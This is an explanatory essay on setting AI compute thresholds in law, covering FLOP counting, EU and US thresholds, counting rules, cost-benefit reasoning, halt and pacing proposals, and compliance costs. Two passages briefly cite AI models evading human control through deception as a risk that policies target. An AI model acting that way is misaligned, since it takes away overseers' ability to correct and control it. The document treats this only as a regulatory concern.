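# Choosing an AI compute threshold by its policy purpose, and combining compute with other scope criteria

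## What a compute threshold is and what it does in a law

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or policy, that determines which AI models a rule covers. It refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the first government measure to include a compute threshold, set it ten times higher, at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's legislature also chose 10^26 in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed.

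### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations while the computer works out the prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It takes part in roughly four more when the computer runs backward through the model to find how each parameter should change. Hence a rule of thumb:

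training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, the kind of arithmetic most AI training uses. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the same figure for this model. That figure is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one.

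FLOP here is a count of operations, though readers often mistake it for a speed. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, while compute is the total number performed over the whole job, just as a car's speed differs from the distance it covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of one NVIDIA A100, a common training chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a single chip would need about 3,800 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is why developers use many thousands of chips at once.

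A second way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts either method and illustrates this one with a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100. At half the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures, because a wide gap between them suggests that someone has miscounted or misreported.

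Neither method is exact. The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have passed 10^25. This error matters a good deal near the threshold but hardly at all far from it. Heim and Koessler point out that the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate small differences in method change the date at which developers reach a given threshold by months at most.

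### Why compute, of all things

Lawmakers count the operations used to train a model because this count, called training compute, partly predicts what the model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, meaning the size of its prediction errors on text. As compute increases, with data and parameters increased to match, loss falls quite smoothly. Erben and colleagues show this pattern in data on 231 language models.

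Loss predicts useful ability less reliably than compute predicts loss. A model's average score over many tasks rises with compute, but its score on any one task is hard to predict. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose smaller versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, which is a reasonable point for a regulator worried about, say, a working cyberattack. Risk depends not only on a model's ability but also on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. Compute is therefore an imperfect guide to loss, as loss is to ability and ability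 is to risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk but still recommend using it.

A law needs a test that a company can apply to itself before the regulated model exists, and a compute threshold is such a test. Before spending tens of millions of dollars on chips, a developer has already fixed the model's size and the amount of data, which are the only inputs the formula above needs. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run starts, developers know with fair certainty whether a model will cross a threshold. The EU's notification rule relies on this foresight by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model to test. That is too late to impose a duty to secure the training run, because there may already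 have been something to steal.

Compute is also costly to reduce. A company can tune a model to score worse on a known test of dangerous skills and lose little else. With the same methods and fewer operations, it simply gets a weaker model, which is the outcome a cautious regulator would have wanted in the first place. (Better methods do lower the compute that a given ability requires, and that slowly wears away any fixed number.)

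A high compute threshold also excludes university groups and most start-ups without naming them, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for one of 10^25. They assume a rental price they describe as rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and earlier experiments.

Both papers add that outsiders can check the count. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hour records reveal nothing about a model's design. This is the weakest advantage so far. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU AI Act gives anyone authority to demand such records, and they doubt that, without new laws or international agreements, regulators can reliably find undeclared training runs.

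### Who falls under the rule, and what they must do

A compute threshold is a scope criterion, the test that determines which developers a rule covers. It does not determine their duties, or what the rule requires of them. Lawmakers have attached quite different duties to similar thresholds.

Under the American order, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its training plans, describe how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, has extra duties once training passes 10^25 operations, because the law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate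 the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep both the model and its hardware secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The same EU regime sets two more compute thresholds. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties for these models are lighter than those for systemic-risk models and mainly concern documentation and copyright. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama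 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the total training compute that triggers the systemic-risk rules. Few companies adapting a model of that size will come near this amount.

Arguments about a compute threshold are often arguments about the duty it triggers. A developer who would readily send the government a two-page notice at 10^25 might fight a permit requirement at the same number. Heim and Koessler list five linked choices for a lawmaker: the risks to counter, the models that could pose them, the metric that picks out those models, the value of the metric at which the risks begin, and the requirements above that value. They link the last three by proposing that a cruder metric should carry less burdensome and less final duties, while a metric closer to the actual risk may carry heavier ones. Other things equal, a stricter duty calls for a higher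 threshold.

Under this rule, a compute threshold is what they call an initial filter. Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige its developer to find out what the model can do. The safeguards the developer needs then depend on the findings. Pistillo and colleagues similarly describe the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also describes compute as one of several possible triggers for testing capabilities directly.

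Other fields of law also use thresholds to trigger closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. EU law on online platforms requires services with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to assess systemic risks. Reaching that number of users does not prove that a service is harmful. Similarly, the developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations must assess its risks, but may find nothing of concern.

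Safeguards that a developer adopts because of compute alone should therefore be provisional, and Heim and Koessler want companies to be able to drop them once testing shows that the model does not need them. They concede that the EU AI Act's duties to reduce risk and maintain security seem too demanding for a threshold that serves only as a filter, but reply that the Act's codes of practice can tie particular measures to test results. This was a hope, since the codes had not yet been published when they wrote in 2024.

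The other consequence is that most rules on AI should not depend on compute. A biased hiring tool harms people through how an employer uses it, however much compute its training took. A model of any size can infringe copyright. Heim and Koessler say that rules for such harms, as well as criminal law and liability for damage, should apply regardless of compute.

### The counting rule is part of the scope

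A threshold of 10^25 operations is incomplete without a rule for which operations to count. By convention, estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, varied body of text. They omit trial runs and all later training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The EU AI Act instead counts the cumulative compute of all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model.

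Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws they rely on describe pre-training. Fine-tuning typically added about 1% to total compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the information gained from a new count each time would be far too small to justify the burden.

The second of these arguments is weaker now. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, which they say they probably would not have predicted a year earlier. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and fine-tuning adds 1%, the model stays below 10^25 whether or not the rule counts fine-tuning. If later stages make up 20% of the total instead, the cumulative count is about 1.06 × 10^25,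 so the model exceeds the EU's threshold but would not exceed one that counted only pre-training.

For this reason Erben and colleagues recommend including by default all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, with exclusions for stated reasons. The European Commission does something similar, and its details show how many small decisions about scope a counting rule contains:

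| Computation | Does it count toward the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the separate models that were merged into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into this one | No |
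| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, probably matters more. The small model can inherit much of the large one's skill, but the compute that went into the large one doesn't count toward the small one's total. There is a decent case for this exclusion, since otherwise the same operations would be counted again for every model derived from the large one, but it leaves developers a way to build a capable model under the threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that comply on paper while escaping its purpose.

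A cumulative threshold, which also counts compute used after pre-training, can still miss large improvements. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If such an improvement takes only 1% more operations, it barely changes the total. A cumulative threshold guards against developers who move a large share of their compute out of pre-training, but lawmakers have to build a margin into the threshold to account for improvements that use little compute.

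### Three questions before choosing a number

According to Pistillo and colleagues, anyone who sets a threshold should ask which models the policy is meant to cover, given its purpose, what burdens and costs compliance will impose, and whether other criteria, used alongside compute, could fit the scope more closely to that purpose.

Lawmakers need to settle the first question, which models the policy is meant to cover, before they choose a number, because otherwise they can't tell whether a threshold is wrong. A threshold can fail by over-inclusion, covering models the policy wasn't meant to reach, or by under-inclusion, missing models it was. The second question, what the threshold triggers, determines how much over-inclusion is tolerable, since an unnecessary audit wastes much more time than an unnecessary notice. The third question, whether to add a second test, can lead lawmakers to revisit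 the other two. If that test reliably releases the models nobody meant to cover, lawmakers can set a lower threshold than compute alone would justify.

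## How the purpose of a policy sets the level of the threshold

Whether 10^25 operations is a better threshold than 10^26 depends on what the lawmaker wants to prevent, not on anything about computation itself. The lawmaker therefore has to start by naming the harm, then choose a duty that could reduce it, identify which models could cause it, and look for the amount of training compute that separates those models from the rest.

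### From a harm to a number

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the broad definition in Executive Order 14110 covered large, general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

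A draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took to Congress in 2026 sets numerical thresholds for similar dangers. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so AI-powered fraud would not count.

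Leaving out fraud matters for compute. Small models can write a convincing fraudulent email, and a threshold high enough to spare small developers would miss most of the models a fraudster could use. A billion-dollar cyberattack takes much more skill, and the models that have it are likelier to be among the largest. So a narrow, grave harm gives training compute a better chance of picking out the right models. (Biology is an awkward exception, because specialised models can be dangerous at much lower compute.)

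The next consideration is the duty the policy imposes, because duties affect the harm in different ways. A notification requirement gives officials time to prepare but does not prevent the harm by itself. A required test may reveal the danger before release. A permit requirement lets the government keep a model off the market, and a ban on training prevents the model from being created.

The lawmaker then needs evidence about which models give real help with the named harm. Testers can examine existing models for this, but the lawmaker has only forecasts for models that nobody has trained yet. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues judged that general-purpose models well below the frontier had not yet posed extreme risks, and that a threshold at that level was therefore unwarranted for the time being.

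Some very large models can't cause the harm a policy aims to prevent, and some smaller ones can, so no compute threshold separates the two groups exactly. The lawmaker has to choose a threshold based on how likely models are to be capable of the harm at different levels of compute.

### An illustrative model

Suppose that a share p(x) of the models trained with x operations are targets, meaning models the policy should reach. Covering any model costs c, which includes the developer's work and the regulator's. Covering a target avoids, on average, a loss of b. Covering a model trained with x operations therefore avoids an expected loss of p(x) × b, and it is worth doing when that exceeds c. If p rises with x, the best threshold lies where the two are equal:

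p(x) = c / b

Now suppose that p is 0.1% at 10^24 operations, 1% at 10^25 and 10% at 10^26, and that b is $100 million. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anything. They give:

- a duty costing $100,000 per model: c / b = 0.1%, so the threshold is 10^24
- a duty costing $1 million: c / b = 1%, so the threshold is 10^25
- a duty costing $10 million: c / b = 10%, so the threshold is 10^26

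This result quantifies the earlier rule that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. It holds only under strong assumptions, which deserve more attention than the result.

The most important assumption is that p rises with x. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) disputes a similar assumption. It argues that nearly every major AI regulation relies on the belief that ever larger pre-training runs are the main driver of gains at the frontier, and that recent events have undermined this belief. Suppose this criticism is partly right, and p only doubles with each tenfold increase in compute but is still 1% at 10^25. The threshold for the $1 million duty then stays at 10^25, but the threshold for the $100,000 duty moves to about 5 × 10^21 and the threshold for the $10 million duty to about 2 × 10^28, far outside the range that anyone is debating.

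The flatter curve also makes the threshold more sensitive to mistakes. In the original illustration, a lawmaker who misjudges c / b by a factor of two misplaces the threshold by a factor of two, but with the flatter curve, the same mistake misplaces it by a factor of ten. If p did not rise with compute at all, a threshold would not help, because the law should then cover every model or none.

The illustration also assumes that b is the same for every duty, which can't be true. A cheap duty justifies a lower threshold only if it still avoids a fair amount of loss, and a notice that leads officials to do nothing avoids none. If a notice avoids only a tenth of the loss that a full evaluation avoids, then b for the notice is $10 million, c / b is 1%, and the $100,000 notice belongs at 10^25, the same threshold as the $1 million evaluation.

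The burden of c also depends on the size of the run. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, the chips for a run of 10^24 operations cost about $700,000. A duty costing $1 million would more than double that expense, but it would add less than 2% to the chip costs of a run of 10^26 operations.

Finally, p describes a model as its developer first trained it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for later improvements, so that oversight starts at a lower threshold. In the illustration, an improvement worth a tenfold increase in compute makes a model trained with 10^25 operations as likely to be a target as one trained with 10^26, so all three thresholds fall by a factor of ten.

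### Notice, risk management, documentation and permits

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was meant to give the government early notice. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes it as a requirement on systems more advanced than any that then existed. No known model had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, roughly five times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. A threshold that covers nobody at first would make little sense for an audit law, but it is reasonable for early warning because the government wants to hear about the first such model before its developer finishes it.

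The figure was also a stopgap. The order required the Department of Commerce to define, and keep updating, "the set of technical conditions for models and computing clusters" that would trigger reports. Until Commerce did so, the threshold was 10^26 for general models and much lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in 2025 and had agencies review what they had done under it.

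The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, based on speed. A company had to report any cluster of chips in a single data centre, joined by fast network links, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is about the speed of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. At its full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. At half speed, it would take a little over three weeks.

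Reports under the model threshold show the government who is training an advanced model, while reports under the cluster threshold show who has the computing capacity to train one. The cluster report comes earlier, because a company has to build or buy the machines before it can use them. Officials can also compare it with the training reports, since a large cluster is harder to overlook than a training plan. The order added reporting by American cloud companies about foreign customers. Commerce's proposed rule for that programme, published in January 2024, covered only foreign customers training large models that could be used in malicious cyber activity, and it left room for another compute threshold. The order had separate tests for models, machines and foreign customers because the government wanted different information about each.

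A law meant to manage the risks of existing models needs a threshold low enough to cover them. The EU's AI Act has this purpose, and its threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The British government took the same approach without a compute number at its AI Safety Summit in 2023, when it defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

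The American and European thresholds can both fit the formula, even though the United States attached a fairly cheap duty to the higher number and the EU attached costlier duties to the lower one. This is because p(x) depends on which harm the law covers. With b at $100 million, a $100,000 notice belongs at 10^26 only if one model in a thousand at that size is a target, rather than one in ten as in the illustration. That is a defensible guess if the targets are models that help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction. "Systemic risk" in the EU Act is a much broader idea, so a larger share of models at any given size will qualify. Alternatively, American officials may simply have wanted an interim number that nobody would object to.

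The case for requiring basic documentation doesn't depend on whether a model is dangerous. The European Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations, together with its test of what a model can generate, is meant to find general-purpose models of any kind, so that the businesses building on them know what they are using. Nearly every model above the threshold is a target, and p is close to 100%. The loss avoided per model may be small, perhaps some wasted engineering time or a copyright dispute, but the duty can still be worthwhile if it costs less than that.

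A threshold for permits is harder to set. A permit requirement burdens the developer with more than paperwork, because the model may sit idle while officials decide, and a wrong refusal deprives the public of a useful product. In the illustration, the threshold for a $10 million duty would be 10^26 operations, but some proposals start licensing at a lower level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and two of them, by Miotti and by Aguirre, require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 operations.

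Those proposals may still take cost into account. If b is $1 billion instead of $100 million, the same $10 million permit belongs at 10^25. People disagree about permits mostly because those who expect catastrophic losses will accept a lot of delay to avoid them, while those who expect ordinary losses won't.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would require the Department of Commerce to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a particular model. The bill has no general permit requirement, so developers of safe models would lose no time waiting for permission. But the government would have to notice a dangerous model and persuade a court in time, which would be hard if the danger were imminent.

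### Halting or slowing development

People who want to stop the development of advanced AI propose the lowest compute thresholds for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban's limit is a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, and Meta used about 38 times that limit to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

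A reporting law can set its threshold above what developers have reached so far, but a halt has to cover what they can already do. If the largest models have used 10^25 operations, a ban above 10^26 would still let developers use ten times as much compute. The MIRI team therefore bases its threshold on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, which it considers near the state of the art in August 2025. It sets the ban slightly below that amount.

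A halt also has to keep working as training methods improve. Better methods let developers do more with the same compute, so a threshold set just below the dangerous level would soon be too high. The draft treaty would restrict research on better algorithms as well as compute. Other proposals rely on adjusting the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet at least once a year to review it.

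The consequences of a miss differ too. If a reporting law misses a model, officials lose one report and may still get the next. If a halt misses the one model it exists to prevent, and that model is as dangerous as the MIRI team fears, there is no second chance. In the formula, a large enough loss can outweigh the enormous cost of a ban. Say that forgoing a model costs society $1 billion and that stopping a target avoids a loss of $1 trillion (invented figures again). Then c / b is 0.1%, and the ban belongs at 10^24, the same threshold as the $100,000 notice. Someone who thinks the possible loss is $10 billion gets a ratio of 10% and a threshold of 10^26. The argument for a very low ban therefore depends on the size of the feared catastrophe, which can't be determined from compute.

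The draft sets its smaller thresholds for practical reasons. A run of 10^22 operations, the monitoring threshold, takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so a hobbyist won't reach it by accident. The draft also bans post-training of more than 10^23 operations on models that existed before the agreement. Many of these models are already public, so a treaty could stop people from making large modifications to them but not from running them.

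Some proposed bans start higher. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Those four would begin their bans at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27. A ban at 10^27 would not have halted anyone when the largest known models were below 10^26, so it is better described as a ceiling that leaves room for licensed growth.

The two proposals with the 10^27 ceiling, Miotti's and Aguirre's, also cap the speed of computing clusters, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively. A cluster at Miotti's cap would need about three years at full speed to reach 10^27 operations, and one at Aguirre's about four months, so inspectors would have some time to catch a forbidden run. Aguirre's proposal would ban clusters above the same threshold at which Executive Order 14110 required companies to report them.

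Slowing AI development, which supporters now call pacing, is a separate purpose, and recent proposals for it mostly don't use a training threshold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several options. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. For a full pause, the customer share would rise to 100%. Another option would let companies use only AI models at least nine months old in their own AI research. The most ambitious option would cap the risk each company creates at perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which its proposers call enormously high.

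In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how outsiders could check the way companies divide their compute. Each company would log all its work in chip-hours, sort it by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, pacing reduces the share of compute used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%.

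Capability work here means much more than training. It also includes experimenting on algorithms, generating and filtering data, and running existing models to help with any of this. A company under a strict limit per training run could keep doing all of this other work, then make a large jump in capability once the limit ended. A rule meant to pace capability work therefore has to cover a company's whole stock of compute.

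A policy's scope can be a list of companies, and Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to how a rule could be limited to companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want frontier law in general to cover large developers, partly because a threshold on a model's compute may quickly go out of date.

The think tank IFP would instead set thresholds on particular kinds of automated AI research, and move resources away from that research when a company crosses a threshold.

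A halt can therefore cover all developers or only the leading companies. The MIRI draft applies a low threshold to everyone, including developers that have never trained a large model. A rule that made the leading companies use all their compute to serve customers would in effect set their training threshold at zero and leave other developers unrestricted. Small developers would much prefer the second approach, but it would give those not covered by the rule time to catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

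The table puts the purposes in order of their thresholds. Figures are total training operations unless the row gives a speed.

| Purpose | Duty | Threshold | Law or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching small runs during a halt | Monitoring | 10^22 | MIRI draft agreement |
| Basic information on general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy | 10^23, plus a test of what the model can generate | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it |
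| Halting development | Ban on training | 10^24 | MIRI draft agreement |
| Managing the risks of existing advanced models | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 10^25 | EU AI Act |
| Control before training or release | Licence or monitoring | 10^25 | Miotti; Aguirre |
| Early notice of models beyond today's | Reports on plans, security and test results | 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
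| Early notice of who could train them | Report on the computing cluster | 10^20 per second | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
| A ceiling on further growth | Ban on training | 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre |
| Slowing development | Limits on how a company divides its compute | No training threshold | AI Futures Project; Dean and Larsen |

### One threshold or several tiers

Lawmakers often want several of these things at once and may attach them all to one threshold. A framework from the US senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have used a compute threshold for notice of development, for evaluation and for a licence before release. Anthropic's draft bill likewise has a single scope for several duties. It would cover only companies that train very large models and also meet a test of revenue or research spending. Those companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports,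 protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside review.

There is a decent case for a single threshold, because a company has to work out only once whether the law applies to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that an unclear scope leads some companies to do more than the law requires, out of caution, and others to do too little and be punished for it. Each additional threshold also gives developers another number to stay just under, and the regulator another one to defend and revise.

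Duties in the same law can place very different burdens on a company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in a federal law, including audited risk assessments, testing, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz supports all of these but reports that AI companies have promised such access and not given it in full, because it exposes their intellectual property and is expensive. By contrast, a company can write a risk report without letting outsiders read its code.

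In the illustration, a single threshold of 10^25 operations is too high for the notice and too low for the permit. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, p is 0.3%, so a notice would cost $100,000 and avoid an expected loss of $300,000, but the law doesn't require one. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the law requires a permit that costs $10 million and avoids an expected loss of $3 million. Lowering the threshold would require more notices that are worth their cost, but also more permits that are not.

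The Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports two objections to Anthropic's draft AI bill. Safety specialists complained that it would make dangerous models too hard to block, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, objected that a lower threshold for frontier systems could reach much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Sacks's objection concerns who the bill covers, while the specialists' concerns what the government may do about a dangerous model. His objection is strongest if a start-up that crosses a low threshold takes on every duty in the bill, and much weaker if it only has to file a notice.

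Pistillo and colleagues favour considering tiered thresholds, with heavier duties at higher tiers. Their example is the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, under which developers would register lower-compute models and run benchmarks on them, but would need to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit for higher-compute models. Some schemes also set a ceiling on compute, with exceptions such as an international safety consortium or a training run with strong evidence of safety.

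Lower tiers also help the regulator run the higher ones. Officials who already receive reports on smaller runs are more likely to spot a developer who has split a large run into pieces or moved part of it to a contractor. They also collect test results from models just below the next threshold, which are the best available evidence of how p rises with compute.

Tiers still leave sharp steps, where one more day of training can bring a new set of duties. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes a tax on a company's research compute that rises with the amount, up to a hard cap. A gradual tax removes most of the reason to stop just under a particular number, but it suits a policy of slowing development better than one of testing models, because a partial audit is of little use.

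One compute threshold can serve several purposes if crossing it triggers only light duties, such as a notice and an initial test, and the heavier duties depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as an initial filter works this way, and the power to block in Anthropic's draft also depends on the danger a model poses. But test results come too late to determine who needs a permit to train or must secure the training run. A second, higher compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide that.

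## How compliance costs and the number of covered models bear on the choice

A long list of covered models is no reason in itself to raise a threshold. The formula p(x) = c / b puts the threshold where the expected loss avoided equals c, the cost of covering a model, and it doesn't include the number of covered models. If each of a hundred models is worth evaluating, evaluating all of them is better than evaluating only ten. The number still matters because c varies. Twenty officials can't examine a hundred models as carefully as they could examine ten, and a start-up may pay far more per model than Google for the same duty.

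### What the cost consists of

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes administrative costs, such as filing reports, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. For setting a threshold, knowing what makes each cost grow is more useful than this distinction.

A developer has to pay for evaluations and a risk report for every covered model. It also pays for a safety framework, lawyers to keep up with the rules and an incident-reporting system, however many models it trains. Audit costs fall in between. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft under which large frontier developers would hire licensed independent auditors every six months. A company would need two audits a year whether it had one model or ten, although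 the auditors would have more to check with ten.

The difference between costs per model and costs per developer matters because a few companies train most of the large models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations. They come from a dozen developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the models. Lowering the threshold to cover another OpenAI model would add roughly the cost of one evaluation, while a company with its first covered model would also have to write a framework and hire lawyers.

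The cost of delay is harder to estimate. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) describes start-ups that wait while regulators inspect their products, and whose engineers answer regulators' questions instead of building things. Companies record those engineers' wages as research and development, so a survey of compliance budgets would miss them. Successful companies lose the most revenue from delay. If a model would earn $1 million a day, a month's delay costs its developer $30 million, probably more than the developer would pay for the audit. A start-up with few customers loses less revenue, but it may run out of money before the month is over.

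American environmental law is an extreme case of costly compliance, with reviews so slow that they would effectively ban an AI model if applied to one. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 Government Accountability Office report, which found that an average environmental impact statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took 1,675 days.

### What published estimates cover

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act. Laurer and colleagues (2021) put it at up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, and Koh and colleagues (2024) at up to €400,000 for some types of system. Laurer and colleagues made their estimate before EU lawmakers agreed on the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so it can't include the cost of those duties.

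A percentage of training cost is also a poor guide to compliance cost. At 17%, compliance would cost $8.5 million for a $50 million training run and $850,000 for a $5 million one. But the cost of testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends mostly on how many experts the developer hires and for how long, so it needn't be ten times higher for the more expensive run.

Estimates from other fields vary too much to substitute for the missing figures. O'Keefe and Frazier report that California expected its consumer privacy law to cost businesses about $55 billion at first, and that an average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They also give figures for government costs, such as the $7.5 million to $15 million a year that California would have spent on a standards board under an earlier version of a bill on chatbots for children.

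None of these figures gives the cost of a dangerous-capability evaluation, an outside audit, a safety framework or an incident-reporting system for a frontier model. Someone choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 needs a separate cost for each, because a law can require one without the others. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* calls it infeasible for a start-up to estimate even a range of costs, because the rules differ so much between countries and regions. That seems too strong for a single law with a fixed list of duties, but it is a good reason not to rely on any one number.

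### Compliance costs compared with training costs

The best available figures for the cost of training are rough and somewhat old. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* reports calculations from about 2024 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark put the cost of a run at $7 million to $10 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million to $100 million for 10^26, so Heim and Koessler's estimates are at the low end of his ranges. Prices have probably fallen since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the computing power a dollar buys will grow about 30% a year. After two years at that rate, the middle of Clark's ranges would fall to about $5 million for 10^25 operations and $50 million for 10^26. In proportion, 10^24 operations would cost about $500,000. Actual rental prices may not have followed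 the trend.

Suppose a law costs each developer $2 million a year in fixed expenses plus $500,000 per model (both figures are invented). A company that trains one model a year pays $2.5 million to comply, while a company that trains five pays $900,000 per model.

| Training compute | Cost of chips for the run | Compliance as a share, one model a year | Compliance as a share, five models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
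| 10^24 | $500,000 | 500% | 180% |
| 10^25 | $5 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10^26 | $50 million | 5% | 1.8% |

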